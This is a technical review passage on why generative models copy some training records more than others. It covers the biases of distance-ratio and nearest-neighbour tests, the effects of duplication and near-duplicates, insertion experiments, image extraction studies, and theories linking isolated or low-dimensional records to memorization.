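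Suppose e is 1, and half the records have their nearest neighbour at distance 2 and the other half at distance 4. The ratios are about 0.45 and 0.24. Almost no outputs from the first half would count as copies, while nearly all outputs from the second half would, even though the model produced outputs from every record at the same rate. The test would correctly show that outputs near the isolated records are easier to trace to a single source, but it would be misleading about which records the model generates most.

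### Rechecking the table counts

The distance Fang and colleagues defined for tables in 2024 makes accidental matches more likely, because all the numerical columns together count for no more than one mismatched category. If only one training row has a certain combination of categories, every other row is at least one mismatch away from an output with that combination. The output then counts as a copy even if its numbers differ from that row's by almost a third of the full range.

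The numerical part of the formula adds up squared differences without first putting the columns on a common scale. Adult has a column of census sampling weights, which run into the hundreds of thousands. In the example of the divorced saleswoman, the generated age is off by 13 years and the working week by 26 hours, but the sampling weight is off by 660. If the code follows the formula literally, age and hours contribute only about 0.2% of the squared distance. Among rows that agree in every category, the test would then compare little more than sampling weights, and when only one dimension is compared, about 33% of fresh draws count as copies. The reported memorization ratio on Adult is 31%, but its closeness to 33% may be a coincidence, because many outputs don't have two training rows that match all their categories.

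Results for different table sizes also raise doubts about whether the matches are real copies. On another public table, Magic, the diffusion model TabSyn had a memorization ratio of up to 80%, and Fang and colleagues report that shrinking the training set had a prominent effect only at 0.1% of its original size. If the matches were real copies, one would expect the ratio to fall substantially as the training set grew, as it did for photographs, whereas the share of accidental matches could stay the same. Fang and colleagues also found that thresholds of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give strongly correlated ratios. This supports the choice of 1/3 but doesn't test the distance measure, which all three thresholds share.

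The share of outputs that lie closer to training rows than to held-out rows supports these doubts. It is one of several closest-record scores, often abbreviated DCR for "distance to closest record". If a share m of the outputs are close copies and the rest are split evenly, the score is m + (1 − m)/2. Solving for m gives the share of close copies that each score implies for TabDDPM:

| Table | Memorization ratio | Outputs closer to training rows | Implied share of close copies |
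|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31.0% | 51.6% | 3% |
| Default | 19.3% | 49.1% | none |
| Shoppers | 31.4% | 51.4% | 3% |
| Cardio (health records) | 24.6% | 49.9% | none |
| Wilt | 98.5% | 52.5% | 5% |

An even split is the right baseline only if the training and held-out sets are the same size. Adult has 28,943 training rows and 16,281 test rows, so if the full sets were compared, a model that copied nothing would score about 64%. Scores near 50% suggest that the researchers used sets of similar size, although the 2025 paper cites earlier work for the details. If they used the full sets, the scores would be even harder to reconcile with heavy copying.

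On Wilt, the way the numerical distance is rescaled may explain the high copy rate. The formula subtracts the smallest distance and divides by the range, but it is unclear whether the smallest distance is taken over all pairs of rows or separately for each output. If it is taken separately, the numerically nearest training row always has a rescaled distance of zero, however far away it really is, and the output counts as a copy whenever that row also matches its categories. Wilt has only one categorical column, and only 74 of its 4,889 rows belong to the rarer class. Even if the class were unrelated to the numerical columns, about 97% of outputs would match, close to the reported 98.5%. The code is public, so other researchers could check this.

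The main objection to using closest-record scores this way is that they miss real leaks. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The study used three older generators and three tables to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine generator-table combinations, every dataset passed the closest-record test. Attacks on datasets that had passed still scored above 0.8 for some outlying records, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

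*The DCR Delusion* also reports that synthetic data from TabDDPM passed the closest-record test, yet an attack identified more than 10% of the training records it was tried on without wrongly flagging any record from outside the training set. The paper concludes that closest-record scores detect only the most severe privacy violations, such as synthetic data made up mostly of copies.

This objection doesn't make the memorization ratio on Wilt more credible, because the scores would detect copying as severe as 98.5% of the outputs. It does matter for the skew. If TabDDPM produced 100 close copies of one Adult row, the score would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that these scores average over records, while privacy requires a limit on the worst case. Low scores are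 therefore good evidence against copying on the scale of the reported ratios, but almost no evidence against heavy copying of a few rows.

Researchers could settle more by running the distance-ratio test on held-out rows and subtracting the result, both overall and for each training row. Yao and colleagues describe a common privacy test that already does something similar, comparing the ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance for synthetic rows with the same ratio for held-out rows. The 2025 paper on table copying has no such baseline, so readers can't tell from its counts which rows are copies and which are ordinary rows that happen to meet the threshold.

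### Why central records are often nearest neighbours

Some studies skip the threshold and assign each output to its nearest training record. These counts have a different bias, called hubness, in which a few points in high-dimensional data are the nearest neighbours of very many others.

Researchers measure hubness with the k-occurrence N_k(x), the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours, but some points (hubs) have far more and others (antihubs) have none. One summary is the skewness of these numbers: the average cubed deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when there are a few extreme hubs. Another is the Robin Hood score, which for m points is

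H = (sum of |N_k(x) − k| over all points) / (2k(m − 1))

and gives the share of neighbour links that would have to move to give every point the same number.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, computed the skewness and Robin Hood score of nearest-neighbour counts, with k = 10, for normally distributed data in three different dimensions. As the dimension increased, the skewness rose from −0.10 to 2.32 to 11.62, and the Robin Hood score from 0.09 to 0.35 to 0.61. The data contained no copies and had no special structure, so hubness alone can make these counts very uneven.

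The cause is mostly geometric. In many dimensions, two independent points x and y are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre of the data, so Pythagoras' theorem gives |x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|². Whichever record has the smallest |y|² then has an advantage for almost every x. Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, give its size for normally distributed records with variance s² in each of d dimensions. If two records differ by γ standard deviations in their squared distance from the centre, the more central one is closer to a random point by an average of

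γ · s² · √(2d)

in squared distance. When γ is 1 and the random points have the same distribution as the records, the more central record is nearer to about 69% of them. Among thousands of records, such small advantages add up.

More data don't remove hubness. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion explain in *GICDM* (2026) that nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction of higher density. If the most central points are deleted, the next most central ones become hubs. But hubness disappears, even in high dimensions, when points are spread evenly over a sphere's surface, because no point is more central than another.

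Salvy and colleagues show that hubness distorts scores for the realism and variety of generated data. They built real and generated sets that didn't overlap at all, so the scores should have been zero, but in high dimensions none of the standard scores was. Their correction starts from a rescaling of distances:

new distance between i and j = old distance × μ̄ / √(μ_i · μ_j)

Here μ_i is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbours, and μ̄ is the average of all the μ_i. Repeating the rescaling makes these averages equal across the real data. Salvy and colleagues extended the method to place each generated point without the other generated points affecting its score. In their test with non-overlapping sets, the corrected scores stayed at zero.

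The same rescaling would be a poor fix for the distance-ratio test. An isolated record has a large μ, so the formula reduces its distance to every output. This makes up for its disadvantage in nearest-neighbour counts, but in the ratio test it would make outputs near the record even more likely to count as copies.

Hubness has little effect on the distance-ratio test. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plotted 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, and most were around 25, with none below 20. A hub in such data is the nearest record by only a small margin, so the ratio is close to 1, far above the threshold of 1/3.

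Some hubs, however, reflect real frequencies rather than an artefact. The same paper examined which tokens language models rank among the ten most probable continuations. A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, appeared in the top ten for thousands of contexts, and most of them really are frequent in text. When the model Pythia ranked one of these hubs first, the prediction was correct 39% of the time on one collection of texts, compared with 28% for other tokens. A record with a high nearest-neighbour count may likewise resemble many outputs because the model often generates that kind of record. If held-out data are nearest to the same record just as often, the high count is no evidence of copying.

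Plain nearest-neighbour counts thus favour central records, while the distance-ratio test favours isolated ones. A finding is more convincing when it goes against the bias of the method that produced it. If the distance-ratio test gives its highest counts to records in crowded parts of the data, the size of their copy regions can't explain those counts. Likewise, if isolated records have the highest nearest-neighbour counts, hubness can't be the reason.

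## Records that appear many times in the training data

If models really do copy some records more readily than others, the simplest explanation is that the most-copied records occur more than once in the training data. Websites repeat the same licence notices, quotations and news reports, and shops reuse the same product photographs.

Repetition should raise copying in two ways. First, training takes a gradient step after each small batch of records, adjusting the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. In one pass through the data, a record that occurs m times contributes to m steps towards the same output, while a unique record contributes to one. Second, repetition changes the solution that training approaches. The empirical optimum copies each record in proportion to its number of occurrences, as would a language model that minimised its loss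 exactly.

Generative models reproduce a passage that appears ten times in their training data much more than ten times as often as a passage that appears once.

### Regeneration rises faster than repetition

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how duplication affects copying in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The training data were two collections of web text, OpenWebText (39 gigabytes) and C4 (750 gigabytes). They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data using a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text that puts identical passages next to each other. They then generated a large amount of text from the models and counted how often each sequence reappeared. They scaled these second counts to an output as large as the training data, so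 a model that copied perfectly would generate a sequence d times if it occurred d times in the training data.

Every model fell far short of that, especially for sequences with few occurrences. Only about one in 1,000 generated 100-character stretches came from the training data. But the models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that occurred once. The generation rate rose more than proportionally with the number of occurrences for every model size, sequence length and sampling method tested.

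Another of their results helps separate the two effects of repetition. Doubling the number of passes through the data gives every sequence twice as many gradient steps but leaves its share of the data unchanged. The extra passes roughly tripled regeneration at all levels of duplication. If ten times the occurrences give 1,000 times the copies, doubling the occurrences of a single sequence should multiply its copies by about eight. Extra gradient steps therefore seem to account for only part of the rise.

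It is less clear why copying rises so steeply with repetition. One possible reason is that a model reproduces some sequences about as often as they occur in the training data and the rest almost never, and repetition moves sequences from the second group to the first. If the share in the first group grows with the square of the number of occurrences, the average number of copies grows with the cube. Another possible reason is that small gains in the probability of each token compound. A 100-character sequence has about 25 tokens, and raising the probability of each from 0.60 to 0.79 makes the whole sequence about 1,000 times as likely. The first explanation fits the results of Kandpal and colleagues better, because compounding should make the rise steeper for longer sequences, and they found curves of nearly the same shape at every length.

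Some duplicated sequences occur far more often than others. The makers of OpenWebText and C4 removed duplicate pages, but both collections still contain millions of 400-character sequences that occur at least ten times, and a few that occur tens of thousands of times. The same is true of SlimPajama, a newer and larger collection of 627 billion tokens. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found more than 700,000 sequences that each occur at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama.

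### How the two kinds of unevenness combine

Suppose the share of distinct records with more than d occurrences falls as a power of d, and the expected copy count rises as another power of d:

share with more than d occurrences = d^(−a)

expected copy count = c · d^b

A record has an expected copy count above f if it has more than (f/c)^(1/b) occurrences. Substituting this into the first line gives

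share with an expected copy count above f = (f/c)^(−a/b)

The copy counts therefore also follow a power law, with exponent a/b instead of a. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so when b exceeds 1, copying is more uneven than the duplication that causes it.

The figures from Kandpal and colleagues imply a b of about 3, at least between one and ten occurrences. They did not fit a value for a, so this example uses a = 2, which means 1% of the records have more than 10 occurrences and 0.01% have more than 100. With b = 3, one record in 100 would have over 1,000 times the copy count of a unique record, compared with one in a million if copying were proportional to occurrences.

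Growth this steep can't continue indefinitely. Once a model generates a record about as often as the record occurs in the training data, its generation rate should grow roughly in proportion to the number of occurrences, because the training loss penalises generating a record much more often than it occurs. If the model generates unique records at one ten-thousandth of their frequency in the training data, cubic growth makes the two frequencies equal at 100 occurrences. The table shows how the copies would then be distributed.

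| Records | Share of copies if copying is proportional | Share if growth is cubic up to 100 occurrences, then proportional |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% with more than 10 occurrences | 10% | 95% |
| The 0.01% with more than 100 occurrences | 1% | 50% |

A moderately uneven training set could produce extremely uneven copying. How uneven depends heavily on the number of repetitions at which copying stops rising steeply, which varies with the model and the amount of data.

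Copying grows differently with repetition when researchers supply the opening of a passage and test whether the model can continue it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained three-billion-parameter language models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that they repeated between 1 and 128 times. They used the same 0.1% threshold for extraction as the book studies, but with 100-token openings and 32-token continuations. Under ordinary training, the share of extractable passages grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of repeats and then levelled off.

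This is consistent with the cubic rise. Here, a passage counts only once when it passes the threshold, no matter how much more likely it then becomes. But Kandpal and colleagues counted every copy in freely generated text, where the model also has to produce the passage's opening.

How extraction grows with repetition also depends on the training method. In fill-in-the-middle training, the model learns to predict a missing middle section from the text on both sides. When von Arx and Dieudonné used this method and split each repeat at different points, extraction grew roughly linearly with the number of repeats. It was lower than under ordinary training with few repeats but slightly higher at 128.

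### Near-duplicates

Counting only exact duplicates can miss most of the repetition. Shilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a slightly altered version of a passage adds to the memorization of the original. They generated artificial 100-token passages and further trained four small language models on data that included these passages and altered versions of them. They measured how well a membership inference attack could detect the originals, and calculated how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful.

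By this measure, a version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. A version with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted as 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording. Near-duplicates raised the risk of extraction by similar amounts.

To see how common near-duplicates are, Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. From a search of 5% of the collection, they estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 further versions that differed by no more than 14 edits. If each of these counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, the total is equivalent to at least 3,400 exact copies. One source of such versions is Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template and differ in little more than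 the name and a few facts.

This makes it harder to interpret the curves from Kandpal and colleagues, who counted only exact duplicates. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) raises this problem for all studies that rely on natural duplicates. In The Pile, another widely used collection, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences also had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens replaced.

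Near-duplicates probably make the rise in copying look steeper than it is, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If they grew in proportion to exact duplicates, b would stay the same. But if unique sequences have almost no near-duplicates, while a sequence with ten exact occurrences has the equivalent of 30 occurrences when near-duplicates are counted, a thousandfold rise in copying would give a b of about 2 instead of 3. For copying to be proportional to the number of occurrences, ten exact occurrences would have to be equivalent to 1,000, which seems far too many.

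Larger models may also be affected by content repeated in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning, but they note that they used small models and only continued training existing ones. If Kazdan and colleagues are right, counts based on matching text will increasingly underestimate repetition as models improve.

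### Inserting text a chosen number of times

Text that occurs often on the web may also be simpler, so natural duplicates can't show how much of the copying is due to repetition itself. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text would occur. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into a web collection from which they had removed matching documents. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token collection.

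The table shows how well a simple attack based on the model's loss detected texts inserted into the training data of the eight-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a text from the training data above one the researchers left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Occurrences | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
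|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack is barely better than guessing for a text that occurs once and almost perfect for one that occurs 64 times. The number of occurrences was random, so the simplicity of the text can't explain this rise. Word-for-word copying takes more repetition than detection does. When Wei and colleagues tested the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages that occurred four times already had a measurably lower loss, but exact continuations became more common only at 16 or more occurrences.

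The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted text less than those trained on the smaller collection, even when it appeared the same number of times. The text contributed to as many gradient steps in both cases, but in the larger collection its share of the training data was one fifth as large and more unrelated text separated its occurrences. Predicting how much a model will copy therefore requires knowing the size of the training set as well as the number of duplicates.

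Memorization also depends on when a record appears during training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread the same texts over all of training. Two records that occur equally often can therefore have quite different copy counts because of where they fall in the training order.

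Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data equally often, expecting models to memorize the popular ones better because people discuss them more online. Popularity made no noticeable difference in the smaller of their two models and only a slight difference in the larger. This suggests that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce Harry Potter mainly because the book's text occurs many times in the training data, and much less because people write about it. But Llama 3.1 70B is far larger than both models, and the effect of popularity may grow with size.

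Researchers disagree about how often a single occurrence is enough for a model to memorize a record. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to study training, argues that apparent cases are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. However, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studies sequences memorized by the Pythia models that occur no more than five times, excluding those with repeating patterns. Its test requires a model to reproduce only the next 32 tokens, and exact counts may miss near-duplicates, so these sequences could be less rare than they appear.

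### Repeated images

The best-known evidence for images comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts and was trained on 160 million images. To find near-duplicates, they converted every training image into a list of 512 numbers that summarises its content and compared the lists. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical to each other, they flagged those pictures as probable copies of a training image.

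Checking the flagged pictures against the training data confirmed copies of 94 images. The paper gives a total of 109 after inspection by eye, but it also says this step added 13 images, which would make 107. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so the model may also copy images with fewer duplicates.

The same figures show that duplication rarely leads to copying. The 94 images are less than 0.03% of the 350,000 that Nasr and colleagues tried. The true share is higher, because the search would have missed any image that the model copied in fewer than 2% of attempts. But the model evidently did not copy most of the 350,000 images at a high rate, even when given their own captions as prompts.

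Later experiments controlled how often records were repeated. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a diffusion model on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. These 64 pictures made up about 20% of the enlarged training set, but 33% of the outputs (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of them. Unlike the language models in the 2022 study, this model generated its repeated records more often than their share of the data, so that share is only a rough guide to where steep growth ends. In a similar experiment in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), the model copied the repeated pictures while still generating new ones based on the rest.

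In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus added pictures that each occurred 1 to 32 times, and generated 100,000 outputs from each model. The models copied an added picture only if it occurred about eight times or more. An exact solution would have produced about nine copies of each picture that occurred once and about 35 of each that occurred four times, but the models produced no copies of either. This is the clearest evidence that copying rises more steeply than repetition for images too.

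The rise looks more abrupt than gradual. For the model with up to 800 repeats, López Amado and colleagues measured the highest noise setting at which each picture stays recognisably the same when the model repeatedly removes noise from its own output. The median was 0.14 for pictures that occurred once and at least 1.04 for those that occurred eight times or more. Beyond eight occurrences, a hundredfold increase in repetition raised the median by a factor of only 1.38.

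### What removing duplicates achieves

If repetition causes most copying, removing duplicates should prevent most of it. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without exact duplicates of 50 tokens or more. They generated a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences that appeared in them.

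| Training data | Distinct training sequences generated |
|---|---|
| C4 | 1,427,212 |
| C4 without long exact duplicates | 68,090 |

Removing the duplicates cut copying by about 95%, with little or no loss in model quality. Repetition was therefore the main cause of copying in these models. But the figures are totals, so they don't show whether the remaining copies were spread more evenly across records.

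Some of what remained may come from near-duplicates, which this method often misses. Two versions of a 100-token passage that differ in a few evenly spaced tokens share no run of 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues studied 100 sequences in the SlimPajama dataset. They estimated that removing every version that shares a 50-token run with the original would still leave an average of 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence. Removing shorter matches would catch more near-duplicates but also delete more useful text and leave gaps in documents.

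Image models have a similar problem. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", outputs that reproduce most, but not all, of a training image. Newer systems still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

Repetition also can't explain differences between records that occur equally often. In the experiment by von Arx and Dieudonné, only 3,279 of about 337,000 passages were extractable after ordinary training. Even if all of them came from the excerpts with 128 repeats, 88% of the passages in those excerpts would still not have been extractable. Passages at the beginning of an excerpt were much more likely to be extractable than others. Wei and colleagues found differences even within a single text. Given the name and nationality of a person whose biography occurred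 many times, their models almost always chose the correct answer from a list for most other details, but chose the right occupation less than half the time.

Exact duplicates also can't explain why the copy counts for tables and photographs are skewed, because the distance-ratio test misses copies of any record that has an exact duplicate in the training data. The most-copied ImageNet photograph and Adult rows must therefore have had no duplicates, unless the researchers merged identical records first.

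Nasr and colleagues also found copies of unique images when they tested Imagen, a larger image model from Google. Using the same procedure as for Stable Diffusion, they obtained copies of 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images (2.3%). They then tried the 500 images least similar to their nearest neighbours in the training data. Imagen copied three of these (0.6%), each of which occurred only once. Stable Diffusion copied none of the 10,000 such images they tried.

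## Isolated records, captions and labels

A second explanation of uneven copying is that a model blends similar records but copies a record with no close neighbours, because it has nothing to blend it with. The three unique images that Imagen copied fit this explanation, but isolation can't be enough on its own, because Imagen didn't copy the other 497 unusual images in the same test.

### Why classifiers memorize rare examples

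The best-known argument for memorizing unusual records concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" to each item. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. A training set will therefore include many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation.

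If a singleton's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, similar pictures will probably appear again, and a classifier that has memorized the label will classify them correctly. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the label is useless. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a classifier has to memorize the labels in both to get the benefit in the first.

Feldman's main result puts a price on not doing so:

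expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · expected number of singletons labelled wrongly

τ = average of q²(1 − q)^(n−1) ÷ average of q(1 − q)^(n−1)

The averages run over the possible frequencies q of a subpopulation, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each singleton that the classifier gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so ignoring them all lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points when there are ten equally common classes. This loss is substantial, since the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

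This doesn't show that generative models copy rare records, a claim that needs its own theory and evidence. A classifier can learn that a particular photograph shows a bird without storing enough detail to redraw it. The argument explains why memorizing is useful, but not how often a model would output a memorized record. An ideal image generator that had seen one photograph of a rare species would produce new pictures of that species, and only about as often as the species occurs.

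### When a record has no neighbours to blend with

Merger and Goldt provide such a theory for diffusion models. They start from the exact solution's sum of equal bumps centred on the training records. Instead of letting the bumps narrow to points, they give them a fixed width h, as if the network stopped sharpening them at some stage. The density at a point x is then

density at x = (1/P) · sum over all P records of K(distance from x to the record ÷ h)

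where K, the kernel, is the shape of the bump. For their main result they use the simplest shape, a ball with constant density inside and none outside. Where many balls overlap, the model gives probability to the space between records and can generate something new there. Where a ball stands alone, everything the model generates nearby comes from that one record.

Whether the balls overlap depends on local coverage, which is the probability p that a new draw from the data distribution falls in the ball around x. The training set consists of P independent draws, so the expected number of records in that ball is P · p, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − p)^P.

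| Local coverage p | Expected records nearby, P = 10,000 | Chance of none, P = 10,000 | Chance of none, P = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With 10,000 records, the model almost certainly has nearby records to blend at a point with coverage of 0.001, but probably has none at a point with coverage of 0.00001. Ten times as many records would fill the gaps at intermediate coverage but leave some in the sparsest areas. As the training set grows, copying should therefore disappear from dense areas of the data before sparse ones.

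In many dimensions, the change from blending to copying becomes abrupt. Merger and Goldt write the number of records as P = e^(αN) and the coverage as p = e^(νN), where N is the number of dimensions and ν is negative. The expected number of records nearby is then e^((α + ν)N). As N grows, this goes to infinity if ν is greater than −α and to zero if ν is less than −α. A point is in the copying region if

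ν < −α

or, roughly, if its coverage is below 1/P. Different points have different values of ν, so the same model can copy in one part of the data and produce new items in another. A record made of common features has many neighbours, and on this theory the model should blend it.

The theory explains why a model copies some records and not others, but not very high copy counts. As in the exact solution, the model starts from every record equally often, and isolation only determines whether the result is recognisable as a copy. If the model generates as many outputs as there are training records, it copies each isolated record about once on average and the others almost never.

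On the Adult table, for example, a memorization ratio of 31% would mean that about 31% of the rows are isolated. The most-copied tenth of the rows would then account for about 69% of the copies, compared with 46% if the model copied all rows at the same rate. Despite this skew, no row would have an expected count above one. If a row appeared 20 times among that many outputs, there would have to be another cause, such as duplication or a network that doesn't fit the kernel picture.

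### Tests on photographs

To test the theory, Merger and Goldt trained diffusion models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and of the CelebA portraits. The smallest CIFAR-10 subset had 1,000 pictures, and the CelebA subsets included one of 4,000 and one of 20,000. Each model trained for a million steps and generated 4,000 pictures. They couldn't measure local coverage directly, so they used the average squared distance from each training picture to its 10 nearest neighbours, which is larger where the data are sparser. Using 5, 20 or 50 neighbours gave consistent results.

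For each training picture, Merger and Goldt took the outputs that were closer to it than to any other training picture and calculated what share passed the distance-ratio test. This share was higher for pictures in sparser areas, at thresholds from 1/6 to 2/3 and on both collections. With more training data, copying fell overall and was less strongly linked to sparsity, as the theory predicts. However, the share rose gradually with sparsity, while the theory predicts a jump. Merger and Goldt suggest that the jump blurs because real pictures have a finite number of dimensions.

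The comparison with held-out photographs shows that the arrangement of the training pictures is not the whole explanation. The theory also measures the distance between pictures by their pixels, but a network may in effect compare them by features it has learned. In that case, pixel distance is only a rough guide to which pictures are isolated.

Merger and Goldt calculated the share of the outputs nearest to each training picture that are copies, which doesn't measure how many copies each picture has. Suppose one picture has a single output nearest to it, which is a copy, and another has 50, of which 10 are copies. The first has a share of 100% and the second 20%, but the second has ten times as many copies. The individual shares are also very noisy. With 4,000 outputs and 20,000 training portraits, at least 80% of the portraits have no outputs assigned to them, which is one reason to average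 over many pictures with similar sparsity. And because the ratio test is biased towards isolated records, a higher share needn't mean that the model reproduces that record more often. The experiments are good evidence that outputs near isolated pictures are more likely to be copies, but they don't show that isolated pictures have the most copies.

Merger and Goldt also compared whole classes. In CIFAR-10, pictures of trucks and cars vary more than pictures of planes and ships, probably because many planes and ships appear against plain blue backgrounds. The models copied trucks and cars at a higher rate. In CelebA, portraits with hats vary more than portraits without, and the models copied them at a higher rate too. In an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the models copied the digits at a lower rate than the more varied photographs. Portraits with hats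 could still account for a small share of all the copies, because only about 5% of the CelebA portraits include a hat and the models generated correspondingly few.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues seems to point the other way. They looked for the largest training set at which at least 90% of a model's outputs were copies. Starting from the dogs in CIFAR-10, they mixed in dogs from ImageNet, which are more varied because they come from 123 subclasses. This limit fell slightly. Picture size had a much larger effect. The limit was about 1,000 pictures at 32 by 32 pixels and about 8,000 at 8 by 8, even though smaller pictures have fewer ways to differ from one another.

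The two results may be compatible because they come from different comparisons. Gu and colleagues compared separate networks, each trained on one kind of data. Detailed or varied pictures are harder for a network of fixed size to reproduce, so a network trained on them copies less overall. Merger and Goldt compared pictures within one network, where all the pictures share the same capacity, and isolation may affect which ones the network reproduces. If so, local coverage is a better guide to which records a model copies than to how much it copies.

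### Isolated records and simple records

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, describe copying in terms of local dimension, the number of independent ways an item can change slightly and still belong to the data. Local dimension is high for a portrait, which can vary in lighting, expression, hair and much else, and low for a company logo, which can hardly change at all.

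A trained model also has a local dimension at each point it can generate. If this is zero at some record, the model can produce nothing there but the record itself. If it is one or two, the model might vary the colour of a sofa while always repeating the rest of the photograph. Ross and colleagues propose that copying occurs where the model's local dimension is too low, and they distinguish two cases:

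- In overfitting-driven memorization, the model's dimension is lower than that of the real data. The model should be able to vary the record but hasn't learned how.
- In data-driven memorization, the data themselves have a low dimension at that point. The model has learned them correctly and still produces copies, because there is little to vary.

In a small experiment, Ross and colleagues found two kinds of copying in a diffusion model trained on 100 points drawn from a circle and a single point at its centre. By chance, one point on the circle was far from the others. The model generated near-exact copies of it, with an estimated dimension close to zero, although a circle has one dimension. This is overfitting, which is expected where local coverage is low. The model also copied the centre, but this was not overfitting, because the correct dimension there is zero.

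On real photographs, the exact copies looked more like the second case. Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures each from a diffusion model and a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, then sorted the closest matches by eye into exact copies, partial copies and new pictures. The training pictures copied exactly had unusually low dimensions in the data. For the GAN, the partially copied training pictures had ordinary dimensions in the data, but the outputs resembling them had low dimensions, which indicates overfitting.

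These exact copies don't fit well with the view that models mainly copy isolated records. A low dimension in the data usually means a simple picture, such as an object on a plain background, and Merger and Goldt found less copying in the classes with plain backgrounds. Duplication may explain part of the difference between these findings. Ross and colleagues prove that any record the data source produces repeatedly has a local dimension of zero, so some of their exact copies may be of repeated pictures. Merger and Goldt's ratio test would miss most copies of repeated pictures. The dimension estimates are also imperfect, since they are low for some simple pictures that the models didn't copy.

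Ross and colleagues then compared 86 images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 was known to copy with more than 4,000 others. The model's estimated dimension tended to be lower at the copied images, with or without captions. No available method could estimate the dimension of the real data at this scale, so they couldn't tell overfitting from data-driven copying. They also proved that adding a caption can never raise the local dimension of the data and may lower it. For example, very few pictures fit the title "The Great Wave off Kanagawa".

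### How labels isolate records

The exact solution for a label blends only the records with that label, so a label can isolate a record that has many neighbours in the full training set. For example, in a training set of 10,000 pictures, a point with a local coverage of 0.001 is expected to have 10 pictures nearby. If each picture gets one of 1,000 labels at random, only about 10 pictures share any given label, and the chance that none of them is near the point is 0.999^10, or about 99%.

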